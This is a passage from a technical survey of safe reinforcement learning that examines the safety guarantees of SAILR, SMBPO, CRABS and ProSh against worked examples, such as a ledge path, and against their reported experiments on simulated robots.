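With an exact critic and η = 0, the bound equals the actual risk. In the second row, the rule blocks the learner's shortcut, but the backup policy then takes it in a tenth of the episodes. Over 10,000 training episodes, this agent would fall about 20 times.

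The other three bounds are far too high because the theorem allows for an error of σ + η at every step, and this path has only one risky choice. The last row shows the critic learned from fifty crossings without a fall. It violates the inequality only at the shortcut, by 0.0198. The proof uses only the average shortfall over the steps the shielded agent takes, which gives the true risk of 0.0198. Wagener and colleagues replace this average with the largest shortfall anywhere, because computing the average requires knowing the transition probabilities.

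Wagener and colleagues prove that if a critic's largest error relative to an admissible critic is e, the slack σ is at most (1 + γ)e. If the admissible critic is the backup policy's exact critic, then after adding the error at the starting state, the bound is the backup policy's true risk plus 2e/(1 − γ), or 200e at γ = 0.99. Keeping that excess over the true risk to at most 0.01 requires e to be at most 0.00005. Estimating the shortcut's risk of 0.02 with a standard error that small would take about 7.8 million crossings, including about 157,000 falls.

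An inaccurate critic can also satisfy the condition. One that assigns the shortcut a risk of 0.5 is admissible, and the bound is unchanged as long as the backup policy never takes the shortcut. But when a critic overestimates the risk at one point, it must also raise its estimates for the steps leading to it. If it assigns a risk of 0.1 to a harmless spot halfway along the detour and 0 to the step that leads there, the inequality fails by 0.099 and the bound rises to 9.9. CSC's critic would also generally fail the condition, because its training objective pushes some estimates below the Bellman target.

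### Learning to do without the rule

An agent that always relies on the backup policy may never learn to be safe by itself. SAILR therefore trains the agent on a surrogate problem, in which proposing a blocked action ends the episode with a penalty. In the real environment, the backup policy takes over when an action is blocked, so the algorithm cuts the recorded run at that point and adds the penalty before training on it. The surrogate problem has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can solve it without the Lagrange multiplier that CSC needs.

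The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, no reward after a failure, and a penalty of −1. If the learned policy's return in the surrogate problem is within ε of optimal, its failure probability *without* the rule is at most the training bound plus ε.

This is because the unshielded policy can fail in two ways. It can fail without ever proposing a blocked action, and the shielded policy is at least as likely to fail in this way. Otherwise, it proposes a blocked action at some point. If it does so with discounted probability p and the penalty is 1, it could choose allowed actions instead and avoid an expected penalty of p without losing any reward. Its return is therefore at least p below the optimum, so p is at most ε. With a penalty of R, the extra term is ε/R.

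This argument requires every state to have at least one allowed action, a property Wagener and colleagues call partial. A threshold of 0 or more guarantees this, because the lowest estimate among the actions can't exceed the backup policy's average. Without the property, a learner may accept the penalty. In a small counterexample, one move earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the rule blocks every action. With a penalty of −1, the move is worth 1 − γ, more than the 0 from staying away, so the best policy in the surrogate problem makes the move and always fails once the rule is removed.

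In an informal summary, Wagener and colleagues state that the learned policy's failure probability is at most the backup policy's plus ε. The full theorem implies this only if σ and η are 0 and the critic's estimate at the starting state is exact. A small ε is also hard to achieve. With γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, returns can reach 100. A policy that earns 99 when the best possible return is 100 has an ε of 1, which makes the bound useless.

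### The price in reward, and an objection

The rule also keeps the agent away from profitable but risky actions. The theorem limits the return that the learned policy gives up, compared with any other policy π*, to

2 · P(π*) / (1 − γ) + ε

where P(π*) is the discounted probability that π* would trigger the rule. On the ledge path with a failure budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the shortcut in half of its episodes. A rule with η = 0 would block it each time, so P(π*) is 0.5 if the choice comes at the first step. The bound is then 100, the largest return there is.

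In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that SAILR's guarantee on simple regret depends on interventions becoming rarer over time, and that Wagener and colleagues give no formal conditions that ensure this. Simple regret is the gap in return between the final policy and the best safe one. Wendl, As and colleagues introduce SOOPER, an algorithm whose backup policy has to be safe under every plausible model of the environment.

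The objection is mostly right. As ε shrinks, the learner triggers the rule less often, and an optimal policy for the surrogate problem never triggers it. But P(π*) concerns a different policy, and training cannot reduce it while the rule is fixed. It could shrink if the algorithm improved the rule with new data, which SAILR allows as an optional step but has no theorem about. Wagener and colleagues acknowledge that P(π*) is generally above 0, but they name two cases in which it is 0. In the first, the problem has no real safety constraint. In the second, the best policy never fails and the rule uses the lowest achievable risk as its critic, with η = 0.

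None of this affects safety during training, because the theorem for training covers any learning policy, including one that proposes a blocked action at every step. The safety of the final policy is less assured, since it depends on ε and the theory does not ensure that the learning algorithm achieves a small ε.

### Where the backup and the critic come from

The training theorem makes few assumptions beyond the condition on the critic. The designers must know which states are unsafe, and a failure must last until the episode ends. The transition probabilities can be unknown and need not be smooth. The backup policy has to be safe only from the starting states, and it need not earn any reward.

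The last point matters in practice because hardly any backup policy is safe everywhere. One of the test tasks has a point-shaped robot in a corridor whose edges are 2.5 units from the center line. The robot's top speed is 2, and full braking slows it by 1 unit of speed per unit of time, so it needs about 2 units of distance to stop from top speed. If it is heading straight for an edge 1 unit away at that speed, braking fails. The theorem permits such states. With an exact critic and η = 0, the rule blocks any action that makes a failed stop more likely than braking at once would.

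Wagener and colleagues give several ways to construct admissible rules. Designers can use an existing controller and its exact risk, or combine several controllers by taking the lowest of their estimates for each action. They can also improve a poor critic by planning ahead. Each exact planning step multiplies σ by γ, so at γ = 0.99 sixteen steps reduce σ by only 15%, and a tenfold reduction takes about 230 steps. This planning requires the true transition probabilities, which the agent was supposed to learn. ProSh, a later algorithm, instead learns its backup policy during training, and Wendl and colleagues obtain theirs from recorded data or a simulator.

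### How the experiments obtained them

The point robot earns reward for circling at high speed on a path with a radius of 5, twice as wide as the corridor allows. The backup policy brakes to a standstill. In one version of SAILR, neural networks estimate the backup policy's risk. To train them, Wagener and colleagues laid a uniform grid over all states and actions, started the simulated robot at each of 10 million grid points, executed that point's action and let the backup policy take over. The grid includes states from which braking fails, so the critic learned about danger from simulated failures before the agent's training began. Collecting the same data on a physical robot would have caused real failures.

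Two other versions estimate the risk by simulating the braking maneuver whenever the learner proposes an action. One uses an exact model of the robot, and the other assumes half the true mass. The lighter robot stops in half the distance, so the critic underestimates the risk.

The second task uses a simulated half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that earns reward for speed and fails if one part of its body leaves a permitted height range. The simpler version predicts the height one step ahead and ends the episode if it would leave a slightly narrower range. The other version plans 16 steps ahead with a model of the robot, and each run took 24 hours on a 64-core server. Wagener and colleagues describe the backup in both versions as a reset policy.

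The comparison included a method with a Lagrange multiplier, the same method with a conservative critic as a filter (a stand-in for CSC), and CPO. On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations in training than these alternatives, and better reward and safety without the rule after training. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations, and the versions with 16-step planning were safe without the rule and performed comparably to CPO. The one-step rule prevented every violation in training, but the policy it produced was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues think the rule probably leaves some states without an allowed action, as in the counterexample.

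The theorem explains little of this success. The thresholds were 0.08 for the neural networks and 0.2 for the 16-step planner, at γ = 0.99. If they are read as probabilities, they give bounds of 8 and 20, far above 1, even with a perfect critic. The thresholds are not quite probabilities, because Wagener and colleagues replaced the cost signal of 0 or 1 with one that rises gradually near the edge. In the corridor, the cost starts to rise half a unit from the edge, so a robot parked a quarter of a unit away would collect a cost of 0.5 at every step. Its discounted total would be 50 although it never fails, while the theorem requires estimates below 1.

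With the original cost signal instead of the gradual one, neither the neural networks nor the model with the wrong mass kept training safe while still producing a good policy. Under the wrong model, violations kept accumulating and the learned policy deteriorated. Only the exact model with η = 0, the version closest to meeting the theorem's premises, still worked. Wagener and colleagues attribute the other failures to a large σ. The gradual cost signal hid errors in the critic by making the rule intervene earlier, but designing it required knowing the distance to the unsafe region, which a failure signal does not provide.

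Wendl and colleagues later tested SAILR with a braking backup on a navigation task, starting from a policy trained with a goal twice as large. The agent stayed within its cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER, which used the earlier policy both as its starting point and as its backup. Braking kept the robot safe but did not move it closer to the goal.

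## SMBPO: a bound that rests on a learned model and a short time to failure

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), does not need a backup policy. SAILR does, because it compares each action with a policy that exists before training starts. The SMBPO agent learns a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and it trains its policy mostly on steps simulated with this model. Simulated failures do no damage, so the agent can in principle learn to avoid a failure it has never experienced in the real environment.

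SMBPO has no separate safety critic. A single critic estimates the return, and each failure carries a penalty so large that any action sequence that ends in failure scores worse than a safe one. The engineer must supply a rule that identifies failure states. The algorithm applies this rule to simulated states too, whereas CSC's cost signal covers only states that the agent has reached.

### The size of the penalty

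Thomas and colleagues give the example of a car that is so close to a pedestrian, and moving so fast, that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. They call such a state irrecoverable. The engineer doesn't have to identify irrecoverable states, but the theory assumes that there is a number H* such that every irrecoverable state leads to failure within H* steps, whatever the agent does. For the car, H* is at most the number of steps it needs to stop.

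The theory also assumes a deterministic environment, in which each action has exactly one outcome. In the modified problem that the agent solves, a failed state lasts forever and earns −C at every step. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max. The required C follows in three steps:

1. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H* steps and −C at every step after that. Its return is at most [r_max · (1 − γ^H*) − C · γ^H*] / (1 − γ).
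2. An action that leads to a safe state leaves the agent a way to avoid failure forever. Even at the lowest reward, the best return from there is at least r_min / (1 − γ).
3. Every unsafe action scores below every safe one if the first return is smaller than the second. Solving for C gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max

An optimal policy for the modified problem then never takes an unsafe action. The penalty has to grow with H* because discounting shrinks the penalty for a failure that lies further ahead. The table gives the minimum C for rewards between 0 and 1.

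| Steps to failure, H* | Minimum C at γ = 0.99 | Minimum C at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.106 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.73 | about 37,600 |
| 500 | 151 | about 8 × 10²² |

The agent receives a penalty of C at every step after a failure, so the total discounted penalty at γ = 0.99 is 100C, or about 10.6 for a horizon of 10 steps and 173 for 100 steps. The highest possible return is 100.

The derivation has a small error in the exponent, which should be H* + 1 because an unsafe action may take one step to reach the irrecoverable state and failure may then take another H* steps. The correction raises the minimum C from 0.106 to 0.117 when H* is 10 and from 1.73 to 1.76 when H* is 100.

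In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result from the same premise. They show that a sufficient penalty always exists, that any larger one also works, and that the sufficient penalty in their formula grows exponentially with the time to failure. However, they warn that a very large penalty can make the agent explore poorly and make the learning problem numerically unstable.

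### When failure takes longer than expected

Nobody can calculate H* without knowing the dynamics, so the designer has to guess. Suppose the designer sets the penalty C to 0.106, which is enough for failures that happen within 10 steps, but one action leads to a failure that takes 30 steps. If the agent earns the full reward of 1 per step until then, the action's return is about 18. A safe policy that earns 0.1 per step has a return of 10, so the optimal agent chooses the action that leads to failure. A harm that appears very late would require a very large penalty even if its delay were known.

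Some systems may have no finite H*. For example, a pole that has tipped slightly past the point where its motor can still hold it might double its distance from that point at every step until it falls. If it started at a thousandth of the distance at which it counts as fallen, it would fall in 10 steps. If it started at 10⁻³⁰ of that distance, it would take 100 steps, and starting closer would take longer still. Massiani and colleagues point out that a limit on the time to failure conflicts with Lipschitz dynamics in continuous time, in which a small change in the state changes the motion only slightly.

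They don't think this invalidates the premise, because models with such dynamics often predict long times to failure that don't match observations. In the pole example, starting within 10⁻³⁰ of the tipping point has no practical meaning, since any vibration would be larger. The premise is therefore reasonable for a falling robot or a braking car, provided the designer chooses a long enough horizon.

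### From the true environment to a learned model

The penalty makes an optimal policy safe, but finding that policy requires the true dynamics. The theorem therefore adds the premise of a calibrated model, one that predicts a set of possible next states which always contains the true one. The agent assumes the worst of these predictions:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over predicted s′ of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

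In a failed state, the reward is −C and the state never changes. Because the true next state is among the model's predictions, the pessimistic Q-value never exceeds the true value in the modified problem.

If at least one action in a state has a pessimistic value of r_min / (1 − γ) or more, the theorem guarantees that the action with the highest pessimistic value is safe. C is large enough that every unsafe action has a true value below r_min / (1 − γ). The pessimistic value never exceeds the true value, so an action whose pessimistic value reaches this threshold can't be unsafe.

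With rewards between 0 and 1, the condition is a pessimistic value of at least 0. How far away a predicted failure must be to meet it depends on the agent's reward. Let C be 0.106, and suppose the worst prediction is a steady reward followed by failure. The failure must then be at least 10 steps away if the reward is 1 per step, and at least 72 steps away if it is 0.1. Short-horizon predictions are therefore enough only where the reward is close to its maximum, although Thomas and colleagues write that the theorem establishes safety "using only short-horizon predictions".

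A larger penalty makes the condition harder to meet. With C = 10, even an agent that earns a reward of 1 per step needs a model that rules out failure for 239 steps. Raising C to allow for a longer H* therefore gives a guarantee in fewer states.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem covers a single decision. The next decision may be unsafe, because the condition may fail in the next state. Suppose the best action earns 1 now and leads to a state whose highest pessimistic value is −1. The action's value is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the theorem guarantees that it is safe. In the next state, however, the condition fails because no action has a value of 0 or more. A safe action exists there, but if the model is uncertain about it, its pessimistic value can be lower than that of an unsafe action, and the agent may choose the unsafe one.

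The theorem also doesn't bound failures during training. It would cover a training step if the agent had a calibrated model at that point, followed the pessimistic policy and was in a state that met the condition, but the proof doesn't ensure that this happens. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that, far from the recorded data, a calibrated model probably has to predict so many possible states that no action meets the condition. They consider it plausible that the condition holds in recorded states. But the agent takes its first steps before any data exist, so the theorem can't cover them.

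### Random falls and failure budgets

The ledge path is outside the theorem, because the same shortcut sometimes ends in a fall and sometimes doesn't. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random environments, which they did not test. In this version, an action is too risky if the chance of failure is at least p even under the best later behavior. The premise is that every such action leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The main condition on the penalty is

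C > [r_max · (1 − q · γ^H) − (1 − p) · r_min] / (q · γ^H − p)

This works only if q · γ^H is larger than p. Thomas and colleagues remark that q can't exceed p. If they are right, the denominator is negative and no penalty is large enough. The remark holds if some action's risk is exactly p, but q can exceed p if there is a gap, with every action's risk either clearly below p or well above it. SQRL's theorem needs a similar gap.

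The ledge path has such a gap, so we can set p to 0.01 and q to 0.02, the shortcut's risk. If the fall comes one step after the choice, C has to exceed about 100. If the shortcut always ended in a fall, the original formula would require only 0.01, so rare failures need far larger penalties than certain ones.

A penalty also can't enforce a failure budget. With a budget of 0.01, the best policy on the ledge path mixes the shortcut and the detour. A high penalty makes the detour better, and a low one makes the shortcut better. At the penalty where both are equally good, every mixture has the same return, including always taking the shortcut. Massiani and colleagues show this with a two-action example and conclude that penalties alone are poorly suited to tasks that allow some risk of failure.

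### The algorithm in practice

The implemented SMBPO differs from the theorem in most of the ways that matter to the proof. Its model is an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Each network predicts a range of next states, and the networks' average predictions could together serve as the set of possible states. But a finite list of points will almost never contain the exact next state of a continuous system. Disagreement among the networks is a useful sign of uncertainty, but the proof requires the set to contain the true next state for every state and action.

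The algorithm also picks one network at random at each simulated step, instead of using the worst prediction, and trains the critic on the average over the networks. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better than taking the minimum, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hampered exploration. Without the minimum, however, the critic's values are no longer a lower bound on the true ones, so the main step of the proof no longer holds.

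The policy is stochastic, and its training objective includes a bonus for randomness, so it can choose an action that the critic rates as poor. The penalty formula doesn't account for this bonus. Nothing checks the policy's actions before the agent executes them. The first data come from running a completely random policy in the real environment.

Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 simulated steps and settled on 10, with γ = 0.99. They write that the horizon should ideally exceed the unknown H*, but prediction errors accumulate in longer runs because each prediction becomes the input for the next. After every episode, the algorithm recalculates the penalty C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. If a robot learns to run faster and earns higher rewards than before, the penalty is based on an outdated range until the next update.

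### Violations in the experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The half-cheetah fails when its head touches the ground, and the others fail when they fall over. A failure ends the episode. Thomas and colleagues removed the constant reward for staying upright that the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks usually include, so that the reward would not already encode the safety goal.

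Thomas and colleagues compared SMBPO with Recovery RL, SQRL, two methods that penalize predicted risk, and the same model-based algorithm with C = 0. They left out CSC because its code had not been released. Over five runs per method, SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of the model-free methods, "with a fraction of the violations". The paper plots return against cumulative violations but gives no totals in the text, and it does not claim that training was free of failures.

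The version with C = 0, which differs only in the penalty, learned about as quickly but failed more often, so the penalty reduced failures. In a further test with fixed values of C, larger penalties led to substantially fewer violations but slower learning. This matches the direction of the effect the theory predicts, but not its claim that a large enough penalty eliminates unsafe actions.

SMBPO's advantage over Recovery RL and SQRL may come partly from its longer horizon. Thomas and colleagues tuned the safety critics of those two methods over discount factors from 0.5 to 0.7 and thresholds from 0.2 to 0.4. With the selected settings, even a failure that is sure to happen has a value above the threshold only when it is one to three steps away. For the hopper, the discount factor was 0.6 and the threshold 0.3, so such a failure has a value of 0.36 two steps ahead but only 0.22 three steps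 ahead. SMBPO simulated 10 steps with a discount factor of 0.99.

Other groups have since run SMBPO on the same kinds of robots. Zhang and Guo (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction*, trained it three times per robot for a million steps and also found high returns with few violations, though not zero. Their own method, which predicts risk without a model of the environment, did slightly worse than SMBPO on the ant and half-cheetah, where it needed more examples of failure early on, and better on the hopper and humanoid. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (2025) reports higher returns for its own method than for SMBPO on three of the robots and a similar return on the half-cheetah. The method with the fewest violations in that comparison never learned an acceptable policy.

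### Zero violations with a barrier certificate

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021), by two of the three people behind SMBPO, aims to eliminate training failures. Its algorithm, CRABS, starts from a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and gradually enlarges the region in which the agent may explore. A barrier certificate is a function h of the state that marks this region. It is at least 0 at the start and negative in every failure state. From any state where h is at least 0, every next state that the model considers possible under the current policy must also have h at least 0. If the model is calibrated, the policy can never leave the region. Because this condition carries safety from each step to the next, which SMBPO's theorem does not do, the guarantee needs no limit on the time to failure. To explore, the agent draws 100 actions from a noisier policy and executes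 one that stays within the region, or uses the certified policy if none does.

In four simulated tasks, with a pendulum or a pole on a cart, CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs per task. The other methods had at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the simple pendulum. These results exclude any violations before CRABS started. To get the initial policy, Luo and Ma ran a standard learning algorithm with no safety filter for 100,000 steps and took the first version that passed their safety check. The same algorithm had many violations as a baseline. In the two cart tasks, they also trained the initial model on 500 safe episodes, collected by adding noise to the initial policy.

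Luo and Ma say they offer no formal guarantee because their method uses neural networks both to estimate the model's uncertainty and to search for violations of the certificate. They use five networks as a rough substitute for a calibrated model. Their four tasks have only two to four state variables, and they found it harder to learn a sufficiently accurate model with more variables, even for situations like those in the training data.

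## ProSh: a bound that depends only on the critic's error

SMBPO and CRABS both need a learned model of the environment. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) introduces Probabilistic Shielding via Risk Augmentation (ProSh), which needs no model. Unlike SAILR, ProSh doesn't need a backup policy in advance, because it learns one during training. Its bound on the cost of each training policy contains one unknown quantity, the critic's largest error over all states and actions.

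### A budget that travels with the agent

ProSh gives every state a budget x, the expected discounted cost that the agent may still incur from there. At the start of an episode, x equals the cost limit d, minus an optional margin. Whenever the agent proposes an action a, it also proposes an amount y of the budget for that action.

The backup critic Q_b(s, a) estimates the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy could achieve after action a in state s. The backup policy takes the action with the lowest estimate. Before the agent acts, the shield adjusts its policy as follows:

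1. It raises the budget y of each proposed action to at least Q_b(s, a).
2. It averages these budgets over the policy's action probabilities and multiplies the average by the cost discount factor γ_c. If the result t is at most x, the policy stays as it is.
3. If t is larger than x, the agent takes the backup action with probability λ and follows its own policy otherwise, where λ = (t − x) / (t − γ_c · min Q_b(s, a)). This brings the average down to exactly x.
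4. If x is too small even for the backup action, the agent takes the backup action.

Suppose the agent always proposes the shortcut on the ledge path, with γ_c = 1 and a budget of 0.01. An exact critic gives the shortcut 0.02 and the detour 0, so t = 0.02 and λ = 0.5. The agent takes the shortcut in half its episodes, which is the best policy for this budget.

After the step, the budget becomes

x′ = y − Q_b(s, a) + γ_c · min Q_b(s′, a′)

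so the agent keeps what it has not spent. On the path with ten ledges, where SQRL's filter let a policy take every shortcut, a ProSh agent with a budget of 0.05 that always wants the shortcut takes the first two, takes the third half of the time, and then has nothing left. Its total risk is just under 0.05.

None of these steps requires transition probabilities. The shield needs the critic's values for the current state, and the budget update needs them for the next state, which the environment supplies. The critic learns from the same recorded steps as the rest of the algorithm.

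### The bound and its multiplier

Let Δ_b be the largest gap between Q_b and the true lowest achievable cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every shielded policy satisfies

expected discounted cost ≤ x₀ / γ_c + 2Δ_b / (1 − γ_c)

if the starting budget x₀ is at least γ_c times the critic's lowest estimate in the starting state. With an exact critic, the budget spent and the budget carried over always add up. An inexact critic can rate the chosen action too low by Δ_b and the next state too high by Δ_b, so the accounts can be off by 2Δ_b at each step. Induction over the steps, with discounting, gives the factor 1/(1 − γ_c). The bound has no term for how far the policy moves between updates, which made the bound of Conservative Safety Critics so large.

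Hamel-De le Court and colleagues discuss the extra term as if it were γ_c · Δ_b / (1 − γ_c), which is about half of what they prove. With γ_c = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, this adds 0.99 to the allowed cost, while the theorem adds 2. An example shows that the larger figure is correct. Suppose a robot can brush against a wall at every step, at a cost of 0.02 each time, or avoid the wall at no cost. A critic that rates both actions at 0.01 has a largest error of 0.01. With a budget of 0.01, the shield lets the robot brush the wall at every step, and the discounted cost is 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, which exceeds the total of 1 that the smaller figure would allow.

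The table gives the term 2Δ_b/(1 − γ_c).

| Largest error Δ_b | γ_c = 0.9 | γ_c = 0.99 | γ_c = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

If the cost is 1 for a failure that ends the episode, the bound limits a probability, and an error of 0.01 makes it useless at γ_c = 0.99. Keeping the extra term below 0.01 requires an error of at most 0.00005, a precision that would have taken about 157,000 falls to reach on the ledge path. The experiments can tolerate a larger error because they use cost limits of 5 and 10 and a cost of up to 1 at every step. But they use γ_c = 0.995, so keeping the extra term to at most 1 requires an error of at most 0.0025 on values that can reach 200, or one part in 80,000.

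Exploration adds another term. If the agent replaces its action with an arbitrary one with probability ξ, the expected cost rises by at most ξ · c_max / [(1 − γ_c)(1 − (1 − ξ)γ_c)], where c_max is the highest cost of a step. For ξ = 0.01, c_max = 1 and γ_c = 0.995, this is about 134. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest lowering the starting budget by this amount, but with a limit of 10 the budget would become negative. In the experiments, they also added Gaussian noise to the agent's actions throughout, whereas the theorem assumes occasional replacement.

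### Why the error is supposed to vanish

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues list three settings in which Δ_b goes to zero.

One is tabular Q-learning "with exact Q-learning and sufficient exploration". Tabular means that the critic stores a separate number for every state-action pair. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) restates the classical theorem, in which sufficient exploration means that every pair occurs infinitely often. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) proves that Q-learning needs on the order of 1/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples of every pair to bring its largest error down to ε, and constructs a small problem in which it can't use fewer. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹² samples per pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

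This count assumes that the algorithm can sample any pair at will, but an agent has to reach a situation before it can learn from it. For that case, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a total that grows with 1/μ_min, where μ_min is the share of steps that fall on the rarest pair. A shield that works increases this total because it makes the dangerous actions the rarest ones. If the agent takes the shortcut once in 10,000 steps, the 10¹² becomes 10¹⁶.

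The next setting is deep Q-learning with very wide networks whose weights stay near their starting values. This setting is the one that matters in practice because ProSh itself uses neural networks, but the two references for it are weak. *FLAMBE* (2020) presents an algorithm that learns a model of a restricted class of environments, and it leaves model-free algorithms for that class to future work. The other reference, listed as "Bellman Error is a Good Proxy for Value Error", is hard to trace, and Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues argue the opposite in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022).

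A result that does fit the description comes from Xu and Gu (2019), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation*. They prove that Q-learning with a wide enough network approaches the optimal values, but the theorem falls short of what ProSh needs in several ways:

- It bounds the average squared error over the states and actions of the learning policy. If that policy takes the shortcut once in 10,000 choices and the critic rates it 0, the average squared error is 0.00000004, while the largest error is still 0.02.
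- One error term shrinks only with the sixth root of the network's width. ProSh's widest layer has 400 units, which gives 0.37 before constants. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 would take a width of about 10²⁴.
- Another term measures how well such a network can represent the true values at all, multiplied by 3/(1 − γ)², or 30,000 at γ = 0.99. It does not shrink with more data. A later analysis, *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024), improves the rate but keeps an "inevitable function approximation error".
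- The learning policy has to meet a condition on exploration, which in effect keeps it from differing too much from the policy that the critic recommends.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also require the optimizer to drive the training error to zero. Fujimoto and colleagues show that this need not make a critic accurate. If the data lack a transition that matters, infinitely many wrong critics fit them perfectly. In their example, the data contain one transition, from state A to state B, and all rewards are 0. A critic that assigns 100 to A and 100/γ to B has no training error, but its value for A is wrong by 100. In their experiments, critics trained directly on the Bellman error had a lower Bellman error than critics trained by the usual iterative method, but less accurate values.

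In the last setting, the critic learns from a fixed batch of n samples, and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. More data help only if they include the dangerous actions; a million recordings of the detour, for example, contain no information about the shortcut.

### Exploring enough and exploring safely

The bound is only informative once the critic is accurate about dangerous actions, and the critic learns about those actions from their consequences. Suppose that on the ledge path, with a budget of 0.01, the critic starts with a value of 0 for both routes. The shield then detects no risk and places no limit on the shortcut, and the agent falls in 2% of the episodes in which it takes that route, twice the budget. Each fall improves the critic, but by the time Δ_b is small enough for the theorem to limit anything, the agent has already had the falls that the limit was meant to prevent.

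Starting with a pessimistic critic would partly remove the circularity. If the critic gives the shortcut a value of 1, the shield still allows it in 1% of episodes, because 0.01 × 1 just meets the budget. Over 10,000 episodes, the agent crosses the ledge about 100 times and falls about twice, and the crossings gradually lower the estimate. Mixing actions has an advantage here, since a hard threshold would block the shortcut permanently. The theorem's bound doesn't reflect this advantage, because it counts overestimates as errors too. A critic with the value 1 has a largest error of 0.98, which gives an extra term of 196 at γ_c = 0.99.

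ProSh doesn't start pessimistically either, because it has no term that raises risk estimates. The algorithm trains two critics and sets the training target to 75% of the lower prediction plus 25% of their average. This makes sense for rewards, where the danger is overestimation, but for costs it favors the smaller risk and so tends to make the risk estimates optimistic. If the two critics predict 0.02 and 0.10, the target uses 0.03.

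Work on simpler problems confirms that agents cause some damage while learning what is dangerous, though the amount is sometimes limited. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), an agent chooses among a finite number of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. It discards a machine the first time it causes damage, so it finds all the unsafe machines in finite expected time, after one damaging event from each. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, likewise keep the number of unsafe actions constant if the agent gives up some optimality. A robot with continuous states and actions, however, has no finite list of options to test. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), which concerns agents that are certain to become optimal in the long run,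 describes its finding as "a fundamental negative result in the field of safe exploration".

Methods that avoid the circularity bring in safety knowledge from outside. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) collects data with a policy that is assumed never to leave the safe states. The policy is built by hand or from existing data, which the paper concedes may be challenging in some environments. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), a person judges synthetic trajectories that the agent never carries out. On a navigation task, the resulting model recognized every unsafe state without the agent visiting any. The baselines learned only from real trajectories. They rarely entered unsafe states in training, didn't learn to recognize them, and often crashed afterwards.

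Hamel-De le Court and colleagues consider the premise much less demanding, writing that ProSh guarantees safety during training under "mild, practically achievable assumptions". They also acknowledge that safety depends on what the agent has already learned, and they propose, as future work, a margin that adapts to the critic's accuracy to ensure safety early in training. But with a limit of 10 and γ_c = 0.995, even a margin equal to the whole budget would cover a critic whose largest error is at most 0.025. Setting the margin would also require knowing the critic's error, which raises the separate problem of testing a critic.

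### Optimality without chance

The safety theorem holds in random environments, but the result on reward requires a deterministic one. In a deterministic environment, some shielded policy with a starting budget of γ_c · d + 2γ_c · Δ_b/(1 − γ_c) earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit d. Unless the critic is exact, this guarantee therefore requires a starting budget larger than γ_c · d.

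When transitions are random, ProSh can be suboptimal because the agent can't choose how to divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. Suppose the weather is calm or windy with equal probability, and a shortcut with a risk of 0.02 is worth taking only in calm weather. With a budget of 0.01, the best policy takes the shortcut whenever it is calm, for a total risk of 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. ProSh passes on a budget of 0.01 in either weather, so the agent takes the shortcut on only half of the calm days, and the budget for windy days goes unused. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a function that estimates where risk is most worthwhile.

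### Costs during training

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested ProSh on six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark suite, with three random seeds per task. In two tasks, a half-cheetah or a hopper has to run fast, and each step above a speed limit has a cost of 1. In the other four, a point robot or a car either circles inside a boundary or drives past hazards to a goal, and contact with an unsafe area has a cost of 1. The cost limit was 5 for the goal tasks and 10 for the others.

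Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared ProSh with CPO, the related method FOCOPS, two methods with a Lagrange multiplier, and PPO-Saute, which tracks the remaining budget along each run. On the half-cheetah and the hopper, ProSh's cost stayed below the limit at all times. On the two circle tasks, its cost exceeded the limit at the start of training and fell below it "after a few steps". On the goal task with the point robot, ProSh's average cost ended below the limit, but they call every method unsafe except PPO-Saute, which earned hardly any reward. On the car's goal task, ProSh exceeded the limit only when they included the standard deviation across runs. They show the early costs as curves and give no totals.

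Overall, ProSh was safer than every alternative except PPO-Saute, usually at a similar or higher reward. FOCOPS and CPO earned more on both goal tasks, and PPO-Saute earned the most on the hopper while staying safe. The bound can't explain these results, because the paper reports no estimate of Δ_b. The tasks also allow the agent to learn from mistakes, since exceeding a speed limit incurs a cost of 1 and the robot can slow down again.

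## MASE: safety at every step with an emergency stop

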